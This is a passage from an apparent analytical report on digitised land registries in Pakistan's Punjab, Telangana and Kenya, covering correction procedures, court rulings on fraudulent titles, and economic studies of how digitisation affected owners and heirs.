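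The Authority and the patwaris' association disagree about what went wrong. Ali Raza Butt, a deputy director of the Authority, told Mehmood that about 96% of Punjab's land records were digitised. He said the rest were mostly in places with ownership disputes or long-standing gaps in the records, and that the Authority would correct any discrepancies in a record before issuing a certificate. On this view, the certificate works, but some records still need to be digitised or corrected.

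Shahid Ansar Goraya, the association's president, blamed the records themselves. He said Punjab had not carried out a comprehensive land survey for 125 years, and that data-entry errors since 2007 had made the records less accurate. In some districts, several properties share one survey number. He wants a new survey of the whole province.

The Authority has an interest in blaming delays on the unfinished 4% rather than on faults in the 96% it has completed, and the patwaris have reason to criticise computerisation, which took most of their work. But other evidence supports Goraya on the main point. Revenue officials told Mehmood that most objections concerned boundaries, possession, joint ownership, inheritance and pending court cases. Digitising the register doesn't resolve any of these problems. Lahore's backlog also included errors in records that were already digital.

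Goraya's account leaves out the errors that were already in the patwaris' paper registers before 2007. If Dhawla's count of 4.7 million is even roughly right, the typists were copying from poor records. The two explanations are compatible. The old records were bad, typing added new mistakes, and both problems came to light when someone went to look at the land for the certificate.

Joint ownership made this worse. Rana Sajid Yousaf, a Lahore lawyer, pointed out that an error in one co-owner's record can hold up the whole transaction. A brother with a correct entry might be unable to mortgage his share because a clerk misspelt his sister's name.

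On 27 August the provincial minister Mujtaba Shuja-ur-Rehman told the assembly that the government had suspended the certificate for six months because of problems with the system. Dunya News' *Punjab suspends green certificate for six months amid land record concerns* (2026) reports that the opposition leader, Rana Aftab Ahmed, said the patwari system had been better for land transactions and alleged corruption in obtaining ownership records. Another member, Raja Shaukat Bhatti, claimed that records from 2020 to 2026 were not fully computerised. If so, the 96% figure may include areas whose digital records are years out of date.

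The speaker questioned whether the government could suspend a system that the assembly had approved. But according to the Board's notifications, the certificate is based on regulations that the Authority issued in 2025, and a Board order stopped the fards. The government could therefore probably suspend the system without a vote. This makes a failed reform easier to undo, but it also means that the document a family needs to sell its land can change at a week's notice, as it did in June.

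The government has continued to digitise other parts of the process. Dunya News' *Punjab empowers additional assistant commissioners to register properties* (2026) reports that in November it authorised more officials to register property, with every transaction going through the electronic registration system. On 24 November Express News (2026), an Urdu-language outlet, reported the launch of Punjab Zameen, an app for using land services from home. The certificate was still under its six-month suspension in early December. If the suspension runs from the minister's announcement, it ends in late February 2027, far too soon for a new survey of the province.

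## What happened when Telangana removed the ordinary ways to correct a record?

In Pakistan's Punjab, an owner can ask a record centre to correct a typing error, though the inquiry has no deadline. In October 2020, the south Indian state of Telangana took most powers to correct records away from its local revenue officers, under a new land law that came with a portal called Dharani. In April 2025, a different government replaced the law and the portal with new ones, both named Bhu Bharati, and gave officials back the power to correct entries. Both portals are databases with fixed rules, and AI caused none of the errors described here.

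### Sale and mutation in one visit

The new law combined registration and mutation, which farmland buyers had previously handled at separate offices. The buyer and seller booked a time on Dharani and went to the tahsildar, who registered the deed and changed the record of rights in the same visit. The buyer then received a pattadar passbook, the document that certifies a recorded landholder. Unlike in Karnataka's auto-approved mutation, an official still made the entry, but there was no notice period in which relatives could object to a sale.

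The government's aims, as quoted by the Telangana High Court in *Y. Jaihind Reddy Vs. The State of Telangana* (2023), were to end corruption in revenue offices, spare farmers trouble with mutations and loans, and protect state land. The chief minister, K. Chandrashekar Rao, said at the launch that farmers would no longer have to go from office to office, often paying bribes. In March 2021 he told the state assembly that "under no circumstances can land records now be tampered with."

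An officer who can correct an entry can also take money for doing so, or alter an entry that was right, so the government had a reason to remove the power. But removing it also stopped honest corrections. The earlier law, *The Andhra Pradesh Rights in Land and Pattadar Pass Books Act, 1971*, had allowed appeals and revision by a superior official. In a 2024 order published by LatestLaws, a legal database, the High Court told the parties to a land dispute in Warangal that the official they had gone to could no longer hear a revision, and that they could apply to change the record once a civil court had decided their suits.

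In January 2021, Telangana's land administration issued a circular that let people apply online for corrections, with a decision due within a week, or 45 days if the land needed a survey. The News Minute's *How is Bhu Bharati, Telangana's new land records system, different from Dharani?* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it reports that farmers had to go to a civil court even over a wrong name or area. But the High Court found that officials did not act on most of these applications. Many of the applicants who did get an answer were told only "rejected".

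A correction procedure that exists only in a circular is also legally weak. In a ruling reported on 5 December 2026, the High Court held that circulars cannot give revenue officials powers the law has not given them (Vamshidhar 2026, *Revenue Officials Cannot Act As Civil Courts In Land Title Disputes*).

### The High Court's list of 21 problems

The owners in the 2023 case wanted certified copies of their deeds and inheritance papers. A tahsildar replied that the office had uploaded scans to Dharani, given the originals to the buyers and kept no spare copies. He added that the law had no guidelines on certified copies. The judge, K. Lakshman, ordered the head of the state's land administration to appear in person, who told him that people could apply for copies through another online service.

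The judge then listed 21 problems that he kept seeing in such cases. Dharani had no option to add a missing survey number, divide jointly bought land, or take a plot off the government's list of prohibited land when it was there by mistake. If a court case concerned part of a survey number, officials often blocked sales of all the land under that number. A farmer from Adilabad district who could not read said that officials had rejected her correction request because she had used the wrong module of the website.

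The 2020 law gave a passbook the same evidentiary value as a registered deed, but the judge wrote that Dharani's problems cast doubt on that value. He gave the government four weeks to address the list.

This order is especially useful evidence because most other criticism of Dharani came from people who had taken sides in state politics. It shows what kinds of problems reached the court, but not how common they were.

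### A thousand farmers near an industrial park

N. Venkattaiah grew rice and vegetables on three acres in Kurmidda, one of the villages where the state wanted land for an industrial park called Hyderabad Pharma City. In August 2021 a neighbour rang to tell him that he was no longer listed as the owner on Dharani. His survey number and area were still correct, but the entry now named the state's industrial infrastructure corporation as the owner. Article 14's *As Telangana Industrialises, Names Of Hundreds Of Farmers Disappear* (2022) reports that this had happened to about 1,000 farmers in at least four villages. Most of them were protesting against the acquisition.

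The district collector told the High Court that the mistake was "a technical error but not intentional". In December 2021 the court ordered the state to restore the names and pay the farm support that the farmers had missed. By June 2022 the state had done neither.

The farmers allege that officials removed their names to pressure them into giving up the land, and nobody has proved or disproved this. A local revenue official said the mistake happened while staff were updating the records of farmers who had agreed to the acquisition. That would explain why the mistake affected the protesters, since replacing the name of a farmer who had agreed was not a mistake. But it does not explain the ten months that followed.

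The same official blamed the delay on Dharani, which he said had no option for this correction. Carrying out even a High Court order therefore depended on what the software allowed. Another official said that staff could fix a misspelt name but not replace a whole one. Only data-entry operators working for a private contractor could change the database, and farmers had no access to them.

Meanwhile, the farmers stopped receiving Rythu Bandhu, a state payment of 5,000 rupees an acre each season for people listed on Dharani. A farmer with three acres would have lost 45,000 rupees over the three seasons missed by June 2022. An official told Article 14 that the farmers were unlikely to get this money, although the court had ordered the state to pay it.

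### A buyer without a passbook

Gaddamidi Rajeshwari bought 1.28 acres in the village of Barwad in 2018 for 30,000 rupees. She had a title deed but no passbook, and until the end of 2019 her husband, Ramulu, went to the tahsildar's office at least twice a month to ask for one. The couple hoped that Dharani would solve the problem. When they checked the portal in 2020, their land's survey number was missing, and nobody could add it.

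The couple applied to the district collector's office in November 2022 and then visited the revenue offices every week. Each visit took most of the day and cost each of them 45 rupees in bus fares. People's Archive of Rural India reports that after five years Rajeshwari still had no passbook. The couple estimate that they missed about 40,000 rupees in farm payments, more than they had paid for the land. In January 2023 they borrowed 100,000 rupees from a moneylender, at 3% interest a month, to buy goats.

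The couple's delay began under the old system, so Dharani did not cause it. At first they were waiting for an official to act, but after 2020 the official also needed a function that the software did not have. The High Court's list also includes this missing function, which corroborates that part of the couple's account.

Mudavath Badya, who is about 80, had a problem that looks much easier to fix. Dharani listed him as "Badya Lambada", using his community's name instead of his family name, and he received no farm payments for his two acres. He asked for a correction in 2021 and was still waiting when the reporter met him. By then, a district official said, staff could change ten kinds of detail, including names.

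### Part B, and land that does not exist

Dharani also had a category called Part B for land with unresolved disputes over ownership, mutation or registration. The News Minute reports that Part B held nearly 1.8 million acres and that hundreds of thousands of farmers were missing out on farm support and subsidised crop loans as a result. Some of this land was genuinely in dispute, including land belonging to religious endowments. A farmer whose holding was in Part B because of a clerical error needed an official to remove it, but Dharani made it difficult for tahsildars to change records.

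Other errors gave people too much land. Deccan Chronicle's *8-lakh acre gap found in land record, Dharani* compared the portal with a land register completed in 1956. In certain districts, Dharani listed 3.28 million acres and the old register 2.698 million, an excess of about 582,000 acres, or 22%. Officials had already removed another 200,000 acres. The districts with the largest excess were Asifabad with 90,000 acres, Mulugu with 34,000 and Ranga Reddy with 28,000.

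Officials told the newspaper that the extra land came from subdivision numbers that did not correspond to any actual land. A pilot survey in Sangareddy district suggests how this could happen. *Agri Land Re-Survey Exposes Huge Discrepancies In Land Records*, by the journalist L. Venkat Ram Reddy (2026), reports that when someone bought part of a plot, staff often gave the buyer a new subdivision number without deducting the area from the seller's account. If a farmer with five acres sold two, the record would show seven in total.

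Much of the excess is older than Dharani, because the state loaded the data from existing records without checking it in the field. The figures also come from unnamed officials of a government that had campaigned against the portal. They measure surplus acres and don't show how many owners had lost land or were missing from the record. But the surplus did cost the state money. If every extra acre had received both annual Rythu Bandhu payments, the state would have paid about 5.8 billion rupees a year for them.

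The complaint counts need similar care. In February 2025 the revenue minister said about 245,000 Dharani applications were pending, according to *Landowners in Telangana left in lurch as Bhu Bharati deadlines keep shifting* (Dileep, 2025). The minister's party, Congress, won the 2023 state election after promising to scrap Dharani. Like Bihar's correction requests, these applications do not measure how many entries were wrong.

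More than 900,000 further applications concerned old sales that villagers had recorded on plain paper and never registered. Dharani did not create those sales, so the applications should not count as its errors.

### Who can correct what under the 2025 law

*The Telangana Bhu Bharati (Record of Rights in Land) Act, 2025* restores two kinds of correction. Anyone affected by an entry can apply to have it corrected, which would cover Venkattaiah and Badya. Anyone in lawful possession of land that the record leaves out can apply for a new entry, which is what Rajeshwari needed. In both cases an official must hold an inquiry and give a decision.

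The owner can then appeal. The Revenue Divisional Officer in the table ranks above the tahsildar and below the District Collector. The time limits run from the day the owner receives the order.

| What the owner is contesting | Who decides first | First appeal | Second appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation after a sale or inheritance | Tahsildar | Revenue Divisional Officer, within 60 days | District Collector, within 30 days |
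| Mutation after a court order or state grant | Revenue Divisional Officer | District Collector, within 60 days | Land Tribunal, within 30 days |
| A wrong or missing entry, decided by the tahsildar | Tahsildar | Revenue Divisional Officer, within 30 days | District Collector, within 30 days |
| A wrong or missing entry, decided by the Revenue Divisional Officer | Revenue Divisional Officer | District Collector, within 30 days | Land Tribunal, within 30 days |
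| A wrong or missing entry, decided by the District Collector | District Collector | Land Tribunal, within 30 days | None |

Until the government sets up a Land Tribunal, the head of the land administration acts as one, so the department that made the entry may also decide the last appeal. The News Minute reports that owners can appeal as far as the revenue minister, but the Act contains no such step. An official can accept a late appeal if the owner has a good reason, and the government may provide free legal help to farmers who cannot afford to appeal.

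The rules made under the Act are stricter than its text suggests. According to The News Minute, only the Collector can correct the record for land worth more than 500,000 rupees. *In Salaarnagar, a slow undoing of Dharani errors under Bhu Bharati*, a Siasat report, quotes a villager who said nearby farmland had sold for 400,000 rupees an acre. At that price, corrections for any holding larger than 1.25 acres would have to go to the Collector. The farmers' leader Sarampally Malla Reddy wants a higher limit for this reason. He also objects to the 1,000-rupee fee for correcting officials' mistakes.

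Owners had one year from 14 April 2025 to apply to correct an existing error, or one year from the date of a new wrong entry. The first period ended in April 2026 unless the government extended it. The time runs from the entry, not from the day the owner finds out, which is hard on people like Venkattaiah, who learned of the change only because a neighbour happened to look.

The Act also treats Dharani's records as the record of rights until the state prepares new ones, and it keeps the usual presumption that entries are true. An owner whose name disappeared from the records in 2021 therefore still has to disprove the entry that replaced it.

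Someone who inherits land must now apply to the tahsildar, who has to notify everyone named in the record and anyone else likely to have an interest. But if the tahsildar makes no order by the deadline, the law treats the record as amended. The Act does not specify whether this applies if the tahsildar never sent the notices. An heir not named in the application might then have no order to appeal against, and would have to ask for rectification or sue.

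Sales still go through in one visit. If the seller's name and the details of the land match the record, and no law prohibits the sale, the tahsildar registers the deed and immediately changes the entry. The Act doesn't require notice to anyone else, but it does require the tahsildar to deduct the land from the seller's account, the step that staff had often missed.

An owner who is in possession can still ask a civil court to declare their rights, and officials must change the record to match the court's declaration. But nobody can sue the government over an entry, and the Act provides no compensation. Officials who tamper with the record face dismissal and prosecution. The head of the land administration can reopen fraudulent changes to the records of government, endowment and certain other land, but the Act provides no such remedy for ordinary private owners.

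### Corrections since April 2025

The government first promised to resolve all land issues in four pilot sub-districts by 1 May 2025, then moved the deadline to 2 June and later to 15 August. Dileep reports these dates in Telangana Today, a newspaper seen as close to the party that built Dharani, but the deadlines were public. In June, officials said they had dealt with 60% of the issues in the pilot areas, though they did not make clear how many cases had ended in a correction.

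Salaarnagar, a village of about 100 families, was one of five chosen for a pilot survey that year. Jabbani Srisailam and his two brothers had inherited almost four and a half acres there, but Dharani listed half an acre of it under a cousin's name. Srisailam said the cousin agreed that the land was not hers. Officials had surveyed the plot, but the brothers still had no passbooks.

In July 2026 a politician from the opposition Bharat Rashtra Samithi (BRS), the party that built Dharani, alleged that officials were rejecting about 98% of applications on the new portal. Telangana Today's *Bhu Bharati portal faces scrutiny as Telangana orders security overhaul* (2026) reports the figure without supporting data. The politician also demanded that the government publish how many applications had been received, settled and rejected, which would let the public check both his claim and the government's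 60% figure.

The years under the 2020 law show that an error can last even when nobody disputes it. The collector admitted the mistake at Kurmidda and a court ordered the state to correct it, but the entry stayed wrong because no official had a working way to change it. A right to go to civil court does not solve this, because a court that settles who is right may still be unable to edit the database.

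The effect of the 2025 law is much harder to judge. The portal, the law and the government all changed within about sixteen months, and officials also held village meetings to clear the backlog. If officials now correct more records, the reason could be the new appeals, better software, extra staff time, or ministers being keener to fix mistakes they can blame on their predecessors. Comparing the pilot areas with similar places that had not yet switched would have helped, though the pilots also got special attention.

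Neither law has done much to correct recorded areas that don't match the actual land, and Reddy reports that the problem has continued under both. The government plans to re-survey the state's land in three phases by March 2027 (Srinivas, 2026, *Telangana Plans Three-Phase Land Re-Survey by March 2027 to Resolve Land Disputes*).

### Fraud on both portals

The most serious problems to emerge in 2026 concerned security. South First reports that in January the revenue department estimated that fraudsters had taken 520 million rupees in registration fees through nearly 4,800 suspicious transactions. NewsMeter's *Warangal* describes a police case with 15 arrests. The police said the suspects had paid the government less than the full fee and submitted forged receipts with altered figures showing the full amount, first on Dharani and then on Bhu Bharati. This fraud did not in itself change who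 owned the land.

By July, people were also complaining that valuable plots had passed to strangers overnight. Telangana Today reports that senior officials told the revenue minister Bhu Bharati was vulnerable because it used technology similar to Dharani's. The government's computing agency, which had built the portal, was told to develop an entirely new system. The newspaper has reason to emphasize the new portal's faults, but the minister himself said the state's inquiry would cover both portals, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Dharani Probes Pile Up, but No Action Yet* (2026).

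Telangana Today has also argued that Dharani limited access, reduced officials' discretion and never had such security problems. The last claim is hard to accept, because a forensic audit of Dharani by an agency from Kerala, another Indian state, had flagged more than 10,000 suspicious transactions by July 2026. The Congress government commissioned the audit, and suspicious transactions are not necessarily fraudulent, but the number still casts doubt on Rao's promise that nobody could tamper with the records.

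As of early August, the state had taken no action against any official, politician or company over the audit's findings, but in November police searched premises across the state. Andhra Jyothy (2026), a Telugu-language newspaper, reports that detectives were by then examining 22,000 suspicious transactions from the audit and had arrested several people in a case involving the new portal.

That case concerned land at Kollur worth 900 million rupees. The mutation needed the Revenue Divisional Officer's approval, but it went through on Bhu Bharati without the officer's knowledge. Detectives are investigating whether someone misused the operators' logins to change the records at night, and are checking other mutations in Yadadri Bhuvanagiri district.

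## Why has land fraud continued alongside Kenya's digital registry?

The frauds behind Kenya's leading court cases began on paper, some of them decades before the country had a digital registry. In Telangana, by contrast, police are investigating changes that someone made inside a digital system. Kenya's digital registry, Ardhisasa, opened in April 2021 and still covers only a few of the country's land offices. Where it works, a buyer can see who the registered owner is, but not whether the state was entitled to give the land away in the first place.

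### What Ardhisasa does

Users can go online to search a title, transfer land, renew a lease, pay stamp duty and follow an application. Moses Muriithi, a property developer quoted by Murigi in Science Africa, says a search now takes hours instead of three days, and a transfer about 30 days instead of months. Officers still inspect the land in person for valuations and subdivisions, and every transaction needs a lawyer.

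The system checks identity partly with one-time passwords. A correct password shows only that the person entering it has the owner's phone or has talked the owner into reading the password out. In the law dissertation *Embracing Technology in Conveyancing*, Ndirangu (2025) treats identity fraud as a continuing concern. Busalile Jack Mwimali, a law lecturer, told Murigi that dishonest people could trick owners who are unused to digital tools into transferring their land.

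An owner moves a paper title into the system by uploading the documents for verification. Lawrence Gachanja, a property lawyer, says searches are immediate only after that. Muriithi says many Kenyans have not uploaded any documents yet.

Jane Wambui, a retired teacher in Nairobi, found a "For Sale" sign on her land in 2019. Someone had forged her title deed, and when she went to the land office, staff could not find her file. It took her months to get the land back, and she believes Ardhisasa, the digital registry, would have prevented the fraud. It might have, because a buyer who searched it would have seen her name, but only if the registry had first found her file or accepted other proof that she owned the plot.

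### Two registries out of 83

In August 2026 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee questioned the lands ministry about the Auditor-General's reports for the two years to June 2025. Capital FM (2026), a Nairobi broadcaster, reports that the auditors found only two of the country's 83 registries, Nairobi and Murang'a, fully digitised and moved to Ardhisasa. Nixon Korir, the ministry's most senior civil servant, replied that the ministry had also rolled out the system in Mombasa Island and Isiolo.

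Both statements could be true, since a registry can start using the system before staff have moved all its records. Even four registries would be less than 5% of the total. Their share of land sales is probably higher, because Nairobi, the capital, has a busy property market. The minister, Alice Wahome, had told Murigi that the ministry planned to reach all 47 counties by 2026.

Thiong'o reports in *MPs decry slow digitisation of Lands system, claim cartels behind delay* that MPs blamed the delay in digitising land records on powerful people who wanted corruption to continue. Some people do profit from missing files, but there are also more ordinary explanations. Otieno, Koome and Mulaku of the University of Nairobi interviewed and surveyed officials, lawyers, surveyors, valuers and ordinary users for *A Review of Kenya's Ardhisasa Land Information System* (2026). They found frequent downtime,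 missing and incomplete records, trouble connecting to other databases, too little capacity, resistance to change and poor coordination between institutions.

One of the technical faults is that Kenya's land data uses more than one datum, the reference frame from which surveyors measure positions. The same boundary stone can therefore have two sets of coordinates, and neighbouring plots can overlap on the screen when they do not overlap on the ground. Otieno and colleagues recommend converting the data to a common datum.

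The *Auditor-General's Summary Report on National Government 2024/2025*, dated March 2026, gives another reason for the slow progress: many audit findings recur each year because nobody enforces corrections. The report also covers land that public bodies hold without ownership documents. The state will find it hard to protect such land in any register because it cannot easily show that the land is public.

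Lawyers had also fought the move to digital transactions. The Standard's *Lawyers society wins round one in land case* describes an early suit by the Law Society of Kenya against electronic filing. A week after the ministry introduced electronic filing, Justice Wilfridah Okwany ordered officials to keep processing searches and transfers by hand until the next hearing. Justice Anthony Ndung'u later upheld the ministry's decision to end manual searches and registration, according to The Standard's *Why lands ministry is going digital soon*. He found that the ministry had consulted stakeholders before introducing Ardhisasa, so the objectors had presumably argued that it had not consulted them properly.

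Otieno and colleagues, by contrast, list poor engagement with stakeholders among the system's faults. A ministry can consult enough people to satisfy a court and still leave the system's users badly prepared. Owners whose titles nobody has verified also have more to lose now that manual searches have ended, because they can no longer fall back on the paper process.

### Which frauds a digital register can stop

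In *Complications that land grabbers cause and Supreme Court's analysis* (2023), the legal scholars Jill Ghai and Ambreena Manji warn that some land registry staff will act dishonestly for money, so documents that look perfect may be completely fraudulent. A digital register would help more against some of the usual schemes than others.

| Fraud | How it works | What a digital register can do |
|---|---|---|
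| Forged certificate | A seller shows a fake copy of someone else's title | Show the buyer the real owner's name |
| Duplicate title | Two people hold titles to the same ground | Refuse a second title under the same number, but not always under a new one |
| Transfer from a dead owner | Someone signs in the dead person's name | Block new transfers if it has a link to death records |
| Company takeover | Fraudsters make themselves directors and sell the company's land | Very little, because the directors appear to have authority |
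| Unlawful grant | An official gives reserved public land to a private person | Block new grants of land already flagged as public |

Wahome says digitisation has significantly reduced fraud and fake title deeds. That is plausible for forged certificates in Nairobi, but she gave Murigi no figures. The court cases cannot show whether she is right either, because most of them concern titles issued before 2021.

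The table describes new frauds, but staff can also copy an old fraudulent title into Ardhisasa, where it looks the same as a valid one. Unlawful grants are the hardest to spot, because the registry issued a genuine certificate. Flagging government land, as Karnataka did, would also help Kenya, but only for public land that no one has yet registered as private.

Digitising Kenya's land records may carry over a lot of old fraud. Under the Government Lands Act, presidents could give public land to friends and political allies. In 2004 the Ndung'u Commission, a government inquiry, reported that land meant for clinics, schools, parks and railways had ended up in private hands. Recipients often began with a letter of allotment, which is an official offer of a plot. The Elephant's *Land Title and Evictions in the Supreme Court of Kenya* (2021) describes how these letters helped turn public land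 into private land. An earlier government inquiry, the Njonjo Commission, had defined land grabbing to include the theft of private land as well, according to *How Officialising Private Land Ownership Contributed to Land-grabbing in Kenya* (2023).

### A missing file and two title numbers

The Supreme Court's *Freedom Limited v Omar Awadh Mbarak* (2026) shows what can happen when a registry loses a file. In 2009 Freedom Limited agreed to pay 20 million shillings and about $1.9 million for some 929 acres near Mazeras, outside Mombasa. When the registry later failed to provide an official search, the company went to court. In 2016 the High Court ordered the registry to rebuild its records from the company's own title documents.

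The registry did so without telling Omar Awadh Mbarak, whose family claimed the same land. He held an older title with a different number, covering 983 acres. He said that his grandfather had bought the land but died before registering the transfer, and that nobody had ever subdivided it. The company replied that the man who supposedly sold it to the grandfather had died in 1967, eleven years before the date on the transfer.

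The trial court relied on the rebuilt file and ruled for the company, but the Court of Appeal ruled for the family. In January 2026 the Supreme Court found that the validity of the company's title was doubtful and that the family had, at most, an unregistered interest. It ordered a new trial to determine, among other questions, why two title numbers existed for the same property. The land registrars and surveyors who might have explained this had never testified.

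The dispute was over paper records, but the rebuilt file could easily have gone into a database. A search would then have returned a complete record in the company's name, with no sign that the registry had heard from only one side.

After losing in the Court of Appeal, Freedom Limited asked government departments for other papers on the land, including correspondence and survey records, and received them quickly. The Supreme Court refused to admit them because the company could have obtained them before the trial. An owner whose file is missing should therefore ask the registry for a search and, if it cannot provide one, collect the survey plans, allotment papers and correspondence before going to court.

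When two people hold titles to the same plot, a court looks for the title with a lawful origin. The Environment and Land Court applied this rule in *Choi & 3 others v Goldstein Group Services Limited & 2 others* (2025). Uploading a title to Ardhisasa first would not decide the dispute.

### The Dina Management decision

In 2023 the Supreme Court refused to protect Dina Management, a company that had bought a beachfront plot at Nyali, in Mombasa. The authorities had set the land aside as open space in 1971. In 1989 the Commissioner of Lands allocated it to Daniel arap Moi, then Kenya's president. Moi transferred it to another company, which sold it to Dina in 2006. Ouma (2025) notes in *Good Faith, Bad Fate* that the lands ministry sent Dina a letter in October 2006 confirming that the plot was genuine.

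In September 2017 the county government entered without notice, knocked down the wall facing the beach and levelled the property, saying it was opening a public path to the sea. Dina sued and lost in three courts.

The Supreme Court found that the first allocation was invalid because the land was open space already set aside for the public, so the Commissioner had no power to give it to anyone. The Court also found no letter applying for the land and no Part Development Plan, the planning document that officials needed before they could allocate a plot. Moi therefore received no valid interest, and neither did the companies that took the land after him. The constitutional right to property did not help Dina either, because Article 40(6) excludes unlawfully acquired property.

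According to the Ethics and Anti-Corruption Commission's summary of *Dina Management Limited v County Government of Mombasa & 5 others*, the land went to the county. The judges said that beach property is always attractive and lucrative, so Dina should have been more careful.

Ghai and Manji criticised the reasoning more than the result. They pointed out that when Dina bought, the law let people rely on the register and barred courts from correcting it at the expense of an innocent buyer. The Ndung'u Commission had argued that this protection never covered illegal titles to public land. The Supreme Court reached the same conclusion without mentioning the Commission or admitting that it was changing the accepted view. Ghai and Manji also thought the remark about beach property unfair, because a buyer cannot be expected to infer from land's current value that it was grabbed.

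Ouma argues that the Court never settled which kind of registration applied. Officials had first granted the plot under a deeds system, but Dina relied on Torrens-style laws. If the deeds system still applied, it was normal for the Court to expect the buyer to investigate the first grant. If the title had moved to the Torrens system, the decision defeated much of that system's purpose. Ouma also objects that nobody had accused Dina of fraud.

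The wording of the 2012 Land Registration Act supports the Court, because it allows challenges to an illegally obtained title even when the present holder is innocent. The rule also has a good practical purpose, because without it a land grabber could prevent the recovery of a stolen school site just by selling it to someone who asked no questions. The critics have a stronger case about fairness to people who bought before 2012, when a certificate was "conclusive evidence" of ownership under the Registration of Titles Act.

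### Later rulings have made the rule firmer

Lower courts had disagreed about whether people who unknowingly bought land with a flawed title could keep it. In 2015 the Court of Appeal cancelled the titles of people who had bought from Arthi Highway Developers, because fraudsters had taken over the company that originally owned the land. In 2019 other judges of the same court protected homeowners in a Nairobi estate whose plots allegedly lay on a road reserve, because the buyers had checked the register and found nothing wrong.

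Later in 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against Torino Enterprises, which had bought land with military installations on it. The judges said a careful buyer would have visited the site and asked about the installations. They also held that someone with only an allotment letter cannot pass on title until the registry has registered them as the owner.

The next major case concerned the Sehmi family, who bought a leasehold plot in Nairobi's Ngara area in 1968. Their lease was due to expire in October 2001, and they applied for an extension that July. Officials were still considering the application years later when the land office gave the plot to a company called Rospatech, under a new title number. Rospatech sold it to Tarabana Company, whose representatives evicted the family in 2014. Tarabana borrowed 61 million shillings and put up a building with shops and flats.

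In *Harcharan Singh Sehmi & Another v Tarabana Co Ltd & 5 Others* (2025), the Supreme Court explained when innocence protects a buyer. Suppose a man legally owns a plot but holds it in trust for his niece. A buyer who pays him in good faith, after reasonable checks and without learning of the trust, takes the land free of her claim. But this protection applies only if the seller has a valid legal title. If the original grant was illegal, the buyer loses "even if he was not aware of the illegality".

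This answers part of Ghai and Manji's criticism, since the Court has now given a reason for protecting some innocent buyers and not others. According to the Supreme Court's media summary (2025), the judges still ordered the registrar to cancel Tarabana's title and restore the family's, and gave the company six months to demolish its building. In January 2026 the Court refused to allow more time, and in June, in a further ruling on the Sehmi case (2026), it refused to review the judgment.

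The Ndung'u Commission had suggested a less drastic option for land too heavily developed to restore. The government could cancel the bad title and issue a lawful new one, for instance if the holder paid the market price. But the Sehmis had lost this land and were getting it back, so selling Tarabana a new title would have left them without their home.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled against Frann Investment, which had put up a four-storey building on land allegedly reserved for the Customs Department. The company said the government had collected fees on the allocation and transfers and had approved the building. In *Frann Investment Limited v Kenya Anti-Corruption Commission & 6 others* (2026), the judges said *Dina Management* and *Torino* had already settled the law on such titles, and declined to consider the company's question about compensation.

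All these Supreme Court cases involved land that the state owned or had once owned. Buyers of private land are not necessarily safer, because the 2012 Act does not distinguish between state and private land, and the 2015 Arthi Highway case concerned private land.

### What a clean search tells a buyer

Mary Njoki, who bought a plot in the Kasarani area of Nairobi, told Murigi that Ardhisasa had confirmed within minutes that the land "truly belonged to the seller". It had confirmed only that the register listed the seller as owner. That check would have exposed the forger who tried to sell Jane Wambui's plot, but a search in 2006 would have shown Dina's seller as the owner, and one in 2014 would have shown Tarabana.

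After *Dina Management*, a careful buyer also has to find out how the land first became private. That means looking for the application, the approved plan and the allotment letter, and checking that the official who signed the letter had the power to do so. The buyer should then visit the plot and ask anyone living there what right they have to it. In the Sehmi case, a buyer who visited before the sale would have found the family still living there.

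Most buyers will need a lawyer for this, and some of the papers will be missing. The ministry could make the search easier by attaching the original allocation documents to each title on Ardhisasa and marking the titles whose documents it doesn't have. That would slow the migration, and many honest owners would find a warning beside their names because the registry had lost their papers. But buyers would see that documents were missing before they paid, and owners would have a reason to look for them before they became impossible to find.

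## Does digitisation make owners more secure on balance?

The Punjab, Telangana and Kenya cases came to public notice because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how many people a digital register has helped, or how many lost land under the paper one. Economists have compared places that digitised early with places that did so later, and have found benefits, mainly in how easily people can get a record and use it. Hardly anyone has counted how many owners lose land through a wrong entry.

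### When one official holds the only copy

The case for digitisation starts with the patwari's control of the village register. Beg (2021), in *Digitization and Development*, cites a Gallup survey about the paper system in Pakistan's Punjab, where 82% of farm households said they had at some time paid a bribe for a land record service and 56% of respondents named incorrect records as the main source of land disputes.

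A central database weakens that hold, because owners can get their extracts from a service centre instead. In a phone survey that Beg ran in 2020, 75% of landowners had some form of fard (extract), compared with 54% before the records were computerised. Beg could attribute only a two-percentage-point rise to the opening of a centre, so owners might have collected some of these extracts anyway, although that estimate mostly captures the early effect.

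Officials also report less bribery. In *Spillovers in State Capacity Building*, Aman-Rana and Minaudier (2024) surveyed revenue officials in Punjab. The share who agreed that citizens bribed officials for land titles fell from 48% to 33%. Officials have reason to understate bribery, so the true level was probably higher both times.

The same economists found that farm tax collection fell by 84% in the districts that digitised first, compared with districts that had not yet digitised. Satellite images and farm surveys showed no matching fall in farming. Before the reform, officials could offer to process a farmer's land papers in exchange for the tax, but digitisation removed that leverage. Some bribery may also have shifted, with farmers paying for a low tax assessment instead of an extract. The lost revenue hurts the treasury but doesn't put anyone's land at risk.

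### What Punjab's owners did with the new records

Punjab opened 150 service centres between 2011 and 2015. Beg used five rounds of a household survey, which covered 7,597 landowning households in the province between 2005 and 2015. She compared changes in districts where most centres had opened with changes in districts where few had. Before the centres opened, trends in the districts that got them early were similar to those elsewhere.

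Once all the centres in a district were open, the share of landowners renting out land rose by 6 percentage points, from about 22%. Farms grew by about an acre, or 15%, as the remaining farmers rented more land. Some owners left farming for other work. These changes were largest among the poorest quarter of landowning households, which suggests that the benefits aren't limited to well-connected owners.

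Renting out land is risky for an owner with a weak claim, because the tenant takes possession. More renting therefore suggests that owners felt surer of getting their land back, but the survey had no question about this. Beg's closest measure was whether owners expected to receive any money if they sold their land, and more of them did after the reform. An owner who did not know their entry was wrong could easily give the same answer. Land sales, purchases and loans did not change.

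The reform also helped daughters inherit property and keep it. The International Growth Centre's *Strengthening women's property rights in Pakistan brings opportunities* compares women whose fathers died before and after the reform. Among those whose fathers died before it, 12.9% had inherited property and kept it, and the reform raised this share by 8.7 percentage points. Heirs now had to verify their identity biometrically, which made it harder for brothers to leave a sister out. About 78% of women still had not inherited and kept property after the reform, but this does not mean they were all cheated, since many of those who inherited nothing may have had fathers without land.

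Some families seem to have found ways around the new checks. Preliminary results show that daughters in landowning families were marrying earlier and attending school less. Women who turned 18 after the reform were also less likely to have a national identity card, and a daughter missing from the identity database can still lose her share.

### Rwanda started in the field

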